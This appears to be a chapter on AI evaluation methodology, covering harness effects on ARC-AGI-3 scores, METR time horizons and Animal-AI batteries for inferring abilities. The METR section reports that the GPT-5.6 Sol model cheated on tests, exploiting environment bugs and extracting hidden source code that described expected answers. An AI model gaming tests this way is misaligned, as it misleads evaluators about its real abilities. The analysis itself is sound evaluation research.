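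ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores for Astra, each with a different harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it remembers. With the Standard harness, Astra had to decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

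| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. Much of the lower score therefore reflects difficulty keeping track of earlier work, not an inability to solve the games. In Firestone's terms, the Standard harness imposes a performance constraint. Human players had no notepad, but they remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter arguably puts Astra in a situation closer to theirs. ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness provides all the information a player needs and that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it.

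Which figure to use depends on the claim. Comparing models under the same conditions requires scores from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. The 99.9% figure is more relevant for estimating what a customer could achieve with Astra and suitable software.

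With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. This contradicted the prediction by ARC Prize, which designed the benchmark, that people would remain more efficient than machines. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

ARC Prize declined to call Astra a general intelligence, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove general intelligence, so it did not move the standard after Astra succeeded. Its reason was that success in the games may not carry over to other work. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Many jobs have none of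 these properties.

Nothing in the published results suggests that Astra won by a shortcut. Its notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order, as one would expect if it had worked out the rules. But even when an agent passes a narrow test without a shortcut, the result can be only limited evidence of general competence.

The eightfold rise on ARC-AGI-3 didn't come with a comparable rise on other tests. According to TNW, Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. It improved at long knowledge-work tasks but got worse at some others, including long-context reasoning. Artificial Analysis released a harder version of the index the next day, so the tie may partly reflect the limits of the old one.

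### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

The non-profit METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 software tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which it succeeds half the time. The standard calculation assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

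log[P / (1 − P)] = b × log₂(h / t)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated when METR tested it. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

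| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The estimate moves so much because the horizon can grow several times over when a few long tasks move from failure to success. For example, if b = 0.5 and the model succeeds on 40% of tasks that take people 16 hours, its horizon is about 9 hours. At 60% success it is about 28 hours, and at 80% about 109 hours.

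Each way of scoring cheating measures something different, and none measures how well the model can do the work honestly. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because a model may cheat on a task it could have solved. Counting it as success measures how well the model gets accepted answers by any means, including ones that would be useless to an employer. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating would be fair if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, but here it removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

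METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based that judgement on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend because the test had added so little evidence. Closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again would be more informative than choosing among the three scores.

Even when systems don't cheat, there are questions about what the horizon measures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated it for 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes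 to 5 hours.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential progress on some capabilities but weaker results where success depends on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

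In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, where the work is messier and the timeframes are much shorter than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. He suggests that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can score them. But staff may hand over different kinds of tasks as models improve, and a company may judge success differently from METR, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of messy work.

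### When a narrow test is enough

A narrow test can predict performance on other tasks well if the same things make the test and those tasks hard. An agent that loses its way in large mazes because it forgets where it has been will probably also get lost in a large warehouse. Fithian's results suggest that, among software tasks that take people more than about 30 minutes, whatever makes a task slow for people also makes it hard for AI systems. The time a person would need for a new task of the same kind is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a model will manage it.

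Such predictions are often more accurate about how models rank than about how well they score. The order of models on BrowseComp, for example, largely carried over to newer search questions, even though the scores fell sharply. A company could have used the old benchmark to choose between two search agents, but not to estimate how often its agent would be right. Finding out which difficulties tasks share usually takes many tests, such as those in Animal-AI, a collection of tasks from animal psychology.

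For some purposes, the ability itself doesn't matter. Suppose that an agent with the ability succeeds 90% of the time in its new job. For the two tests in the probability example, the table shows how likely an agent that passed is to succeed in that job, depending on how often the shortcut also works there.

| Test passed | Shortcut works 10% of the time | Shortcut works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
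| Weaker test (shortcut passes 80%) | 28% | 82% |
| Stronger test (shortcut passes 10%) | 65% | 87% |

The weaker test is almost as good a guide as the stronger one if the shortcut usually works in the new job, but relying on the weaker test would be a serious mistake if the shortcut seldom works there.

A shortcut can work better than the intended solution. Suppose one robot sorts parcels by their stripes, and gets 99% right when the stripe is correct and 1% right when it is wrong. Another reads the addresses and gets 93% right whatever the stripe. The first robot is more accurate overall if fewer than about 6% of parcels have the wrong stripe. Its errors would probably be clustered, though, perhaps on the day a new supplier reverses the colours. A depot that prints its own stripes can check them before each shift, but a depot that accepts parcels striped by others would be safer with the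 robot that reads addresses.

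## Test batteries that estimate abilities from many tasks

A depot choosing between the two parcel robots needs to know what makes each one fail, which an overall score doesn't show. Suppose an engineer tests both robots on a set of parcels where 28% have the wrong stripe and half, whatever their stripe, have very small print. The robot that reads addresses sorts 93% of parcels correctly when the print is ordinary, but can only guess between the two bins when it is very small.

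| Parcel | Robot that follows stripes | Robot that reads addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary print, right stripe | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary print, wrong stripe | 1% | 93% |
| Small print, right stripe | 99% | 50% |
| Small print, wrong stripe | 1% | 50% |
| All parcels | about 72% | about 72% |

A test battery uses many tasks to find which features an agent's success depends on, just as the first robot's success depends on the stripe and the second's on the size of the print. The designer describes each task by its demands, the features that should make it harder for an agent that uses the ability being tested. If an agent's success falls as those demands rise, and stays the same when other features change, the agent probably uses the ability.

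### The Animal-AI arena

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a battery of this kind for agents that move and look around. The agent is a sphere in a walled square arena 40 times as wide as itself. It has one forward-facing camera, so it must turn to see what is beside or behind it. It can drive around, turn, and push objects, but can't grasp them. Green spheres serve as food, and red zones end the trial with a penalty. Experimenters build tasks from these, along with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. They can also turn off the lights, which turns the camera image black.

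Most of the tasks come from research on animals. In one, the agent has to collect food from all eight arms of a maze, and retracing its steps suggests that it doesn't remember where it has been. In another, it has to pull food out of a red zone with a U-shaped block. The tasks form ten levels, from food in an open arena to hidden food and the use of tools. One level repeats earlier tasks in different colours, which should make no difference to an agent that has the ability needed for them.

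Beyret and colleagues counted 300 configurations, each of which had three variants that differed in details such as the starting position. In a later paper also titled *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) counted every variant, for a total of 900 (ten levels of 30 tasks in three variants).

The battery includes easy levels because an artificial agent may be unable to reach food at all, whereas a rat that fails a memory test can normally walk and wants food. Without these levels, nobody could tell whether an agent failed a harder task for lack of memory.

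Beyret and colleagues also showed how much a score depends on the match between training and test. They used PPO, the algorithm from the grid-world experiments, to train some agents on small random mazes of one type and others in arenas with a growing number of randomly placed walls. They then tested the best agent of each kind on four types of maze.

| Test maze | Trained on 2 × 2 mazes | Trained on random walls |
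|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 99% | 64% |
| 3 × 3 | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled | 55% | 53% |
| Circular | 41% | 39% |

The paper emphasises that the second agent, which was trained on random walls, lost less of its success on unfamiliar mazes than the first agent did. But it did no better than the first agent on any of those mazes, so the smaller drop mainly reflects its lower starting point, not a better general ability to navigate.

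### The competition and the hand-coded agent

In the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, developers trained agents in arenas they designed themselves and did not see the test tasks until the competition ended. Halfway through, the best entries passed about 40% of the tasks.

Later, 59 children aged 6 to 10 played four tasks from each level. Voudouris and colleagues report that the children did significantly better overall than even the best agents. The two winning agents, both customised versions of PPO, beat the children at retrieving food in an open arena and did about as well at choosing between rewards. Beyret and colleagues had put human performance close to 100%, but the children also had difficulty with hidden objects, numbers and causal reasoning. A low score on those three levels is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks something children have. The entries were mostly reinforcement-learning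 agents from 2019, so their scores are not evidence about current systems.

Voudouris and colleagues then ran their own agents on the battery. One acted at random. Another sensed objects along 45 rays covering the 60 degrees in front of it and followed a few hand-coded rules, heading for any food it detected and turning left or right at random when it got stuck. They also trained two agents, a standard PPO agent and Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its environment.

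| Agent | Place it would have taken among 64 |
|---|---|
| Dreamer-v3 | 25th |
| Hand-coded rules | 27th |
| Random actions | 60th |
| Standard PPO | 61st |

The hand-coded agent did well on the "internal modelling" level, where the lights go out and the agent is supposed to need to remember the layout of the arena. Its rules keep no map, and its rays detect nothing in the dark. But the lights often come back on, and the agent can then head for the food again, so a good score on that level doesn't require a memory of the layout.

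A hand-coded agent complements a blind baseline, because it keeps the observations but lacks the ability.

### Equal averages and different failures

In *Not a Number*, a 2022 analysis of the competition, Burnell, Burden and colleagues examined how 68 of the agents performed on each of 99 simple tasks with food in an open arena. They described each task by three features that should affect performance (the food's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of or behind the agent) and two that should not (the food's colour and whether it was on the left or right).

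Across all agents, success had a correlation of −0.20 with distance, −0.19 with food being behind the agent, −0.13 with small size, −0.08 with colour and 0.02 with side. The first two are hard to separate because food behind the agent was usually farther away (correlation 0.66).

Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when the food was large and close and badly otherwise, so a user could predict when to trust it. Sparklemotion's success was unrelated to the food's size or distance. It did much better on one side of the arena than on the other, an effect that hardly showed in the average across all the agents.

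Burnell and colleagues next tested whether the features help predict new results. They set aside a quarter of the data and compared several predictors:

| Predictor | Wrong predictions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict success | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| The agent's average success | 33.6% | 17.6% |
| The agent and the three relevant features | 20.6% | 15.4% |
| The agent and all features | 19.7% | 14.8% |

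The fall from 33.6% to 19.7% overstates the gain. The second predictor appears to have guessed at random in proportion to the agent's average. For an agent that passes 80% of tasks, such guesses are wrong 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, whereas always predicting success is wrong only 20% of the time. The mean squared error doesn't have this problem, because it compares the predicted probability with the result. It fell from 17.6% to 14.8%, a real but smaller improvement.

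### Inferring two abilities from passes and failures

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of analysis into a method for estimating abilities. The method is built around a measurement layout, a network that connects each task's demands and an agent's abilities to the chance of success, with a formula at each connection.

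For food in an open arena, they used two abilities, navigation and vision. Leaving out some details, the formula is

P(success) = σ(navigation − distance) × σ(vision − smallness)

where smallness is a measure of how small the food is, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It equals one half when the ability matches the demand. The two parts multiply because good navigation can't make up for failing to see the food. The full version treats food directly behind the agent as one and a half times as far away, and adds a preference for one side and a level of random noise.

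An invented example shows how the inference works. The navigation demand is 1 when the food is near and 5 when it is far, and the vision demand is 1 when the food is large and 5 when it is small. One agent has a navigation ability of 8 and a vision ability of 3, and the other has the reverse.

| Food | Navigation 8, vision 3 | Navigation 3, vision 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Near and large | 88% | 88% |
| Near and small | 12% | 84% |
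| Far and large | 84% | 12% |
| Far and small | 11% | 11% |
| Average | 49% | 49% |

Suppose an unknown agent is equally likely to be either of these. If it fails to get food that is far and small, that doesn't help tell them apart, because both agents usually fail there. Suppose it then gets the near, small food but misses the far, large food. The probability of these two results is 0.02 for the first agent and 0.74 for the second, so by Bayes' rule the unknown agent is the second one with a probability of about 97%. Burden and colleagues call this triangulation, since no single task could have identified the weak ability.

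Their method considers every possible combination of abilities instead of two candidates. It starts by treating all values in the allowed range as equally likely, then uses a sampling program to find which combinations fit the agent's results. It fits each agent separately, so adding new agents doesn't change the estimates for old ones, whereas it can in standard psychological testing methods. METR's time horizon has a similar form, with a single ability and a single demand, which is the time a task takes a person.

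### How well the estimates predict

Burden and colleagues applied the two-ability layout to the same 68 agents on 69 of the competition's tasks. Juohmaru and another agent, AirbrainNM, each passed 54% of these tasks. The table gives each estimate with its standard deviation.

| Agent | Navigation (0 to 5.3) | Vision (0 to 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Juohmaru | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.92 ± 0.44 |
| AirbrainNM | 1.50 ± 0.70 | 1.32 ± 0.40 |

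The estimates overlap too much for 69 tasks to establish which agent navigates better, although the pattern looks like the trade-off in the invented example. Sparklemotion's estimated preference for one side was close to zero and very uncertain (0.01 ± 0.81), but the earlier analysis found a clear difference between the sides on a larger set of tasks.

The researchers repeatedly held back a fifth of the tasks and compared the predicted probabilities with the results, using the mean squared error, or Brier score. Predictions based on the layout were more accurate than those based on the agent's average for agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks. There was less room for improvement with the other agents, because an average of 95% already gives a Brier score of about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for an average of 50%.

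### Food that rolls out of sight

Object permanence is the understanding that an object continues to exist when nobody can see it. The larger battery that Burden and colleagues used next tests it in several ways. One test adapts an experiment in which apes watch somebody hide food under one of three cups. The agent sees food drop behind one of three walls and must cross a ramp to reach it. It can't come back from the wrong ramp, so it can't search by trial and error.

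Another test comes from work with day-old chicks. Food rolls away from the agent, the lights go out, and the food rolls behind a wall on one side. When the lights come back on, the food could be in only one place. The table shows how some simple rules should do on the two tests if the food is in each place equally often.

| Rule | Three walls | Lights out |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a place at random | Right 1 time in 3 | Right 1 time in 2 |
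| Always go left | Right 1 time in 3 | Right 1 time in 2 |
| Go to where the food was last visible | Passes | Fails |
| If no food is visible, look behind the nearest wall | Right about 1 time in 3 | Passes |
| Keep track of the hidden food | Passes | Passes |

The third rule requires the agent to remember a place, but not to understand that the food still exists. It passes the first test because the food drops straight down behind the wall where it was last visible. In the lights-out test, the same rule leads the agent into lava. The fourth rule fails the first test but passes the lights-out test, so both tests are needed to exclude the two rules. An agent could still pass both tests by going to the place where the food was last visible, unless lava was in the way, in which case it would look behind the nearest wall. Excluding that rule would require another variant, such as one without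 lava.

Other variations exclude other rules. An agent may have learned to drive forward and turn left because that route once led to food, so the food must appear in different places. It may also favour walls of a certain colour, so the colours must vary too. A third test hides the food in one of 4, 8 or 12 holes, and increasing the number from 4 to 12 lowers the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to about 8%.

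The battery also needs control tasks to help interpret failures. In these tasks, the walls are transparent or missing, but the ramps and lava remain. If an agent also fails the controls, it has trouble getting to the food, and its failures on the hidden-food tests are weak evidence about object permanence.

Neither of the learning agents that Voudouris and colleagues trained clearly showed this ability. Dreamer-v3 did better than random agents on four levels of the Animal-AI testbed, but not on the level for object permanence and working memory. PPO was close to chance on most levels. These scores cover whole levels, so they don't show which rule either agent followed.

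### A rule that fooled the model

Nobody knows the true abilities of a trained agent, so it is hard to check whether a measurement layout infers them correctly. Burden and colleagues therefore split into two teams. One team invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on 2,188 tasks. The other team saw only the results and had to infer each agent's strengths and weaknesses, using a layout with seven abilities, including object permanence, memory, vision and the handling of lava and ramps.

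The second team's descriptions were right for about three quarters of the agents. The team was especially good at finding a single weakness, such as trouble with lava, in an agent that otherwise had object permanence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in its estimates of object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 across the 13 agents whose strengths and weaknesses all corresponded to features in the layout.

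Two of the invented agents went to wherever the food was last visible. They passed 99% and 94% of the tasks, and the model gave both the highest level of object permanence. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks were lights-out tests that required object permanence, so an agent that failed all of them and passed everything else would still score 98.4%. The layout had no feature that distinguished those tests from the others, so the failures looked like isolated mistakes.

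Burden and colleagues suggest giving the lights-out tests more weight when an agent does well on everything else. Another solution would be to record, for each task, whether the food was last visible at its hiding place. All the failures would then be on tasks where it wasn't, as in a crossed-cue test. But someone has to think of the rule before adding that feature, and the team that built the layout hadn't thought of it.

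### Who chooses the demands

The same problem affects any feature that the designers leave out. One invented agent was good at finding hidden food in the three-wall tests but nearly always failed the other hidden-food tests. The layout did not include the type of test, so the model estimated that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. This was reasonable given the data, because the other hidden-food tests all contained platforms.

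Designers also have to decide how to combine demands. In this layout, the demand on object permanence is the time the food is hidden multiplied by the number of hiding places, so two seconds with six places counts the same as four seconds with three. These two cases may not be equally hard for a given agent, and Burden and colleagues acknowledge that object permanence is difficult to put on a scale at all.

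More tasks can't fully replace such assumptions. If each of 12 features had three values, covering every combination once would take 531,441 tasks. Burden points out that this growth in combinations affects testing as well as training. A practical battery covers a small fraction of the combinations, and the formulas fill in the rest.

Calling an estimate "object permanence" doesn't establish its construct validity either. An estimate is more trustworthy if it predicts results on tasks that the designers made later and in a different way. The held-out tasks in these studies came from the same batteries as the other tasks, so they share any cue that runs through the whole battery. For example, the estimates for the two agents that went to the last visible place were wrong, but they would still have predicted nearly all of the held-out results.

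Designers can also make unnoticed cues less likely by randomising everything that shouldn't matter. In *Articulated Animal AI*, Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024) randomise the tests and use a four-legged agent. They criticise the original Animal-AI for requiring users to set every position by hand, though Beyret and colleagues had already described settings that randomise positions, sizes and colours. An agent that can't walk well will fail for reasons unrelated to memory or reasoning, so the new battery includes one level for simply reaching food and another for walking on rough ground.

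### Training on the battery

The competition kept its tasks secret, so no entrant could practise them. The tasks have since become public, and Beyret and colleagues asked later users to disclose how they train their agents. Voudouris and colleagues reported that they trained their two learning agents on one variant of each of the 300 tasks and then tested them on all three variants, so a third of the test was familiar. Dreamer-v3's 25th place is therefore less impressive than it looks, because the competition entrants had no such practice.

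Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz reserve some of the random seeds that generate their tasks for future tests. This prevents an agent from memorising the exact test tasks, but those tasks come from the same program as the training tasks. They could therefore fail to expose a shortcut, as the unseen levels of CoinRun did. A battery that generates its own tasks also needs some designed by a different program, or by a person who has not seen the first program.
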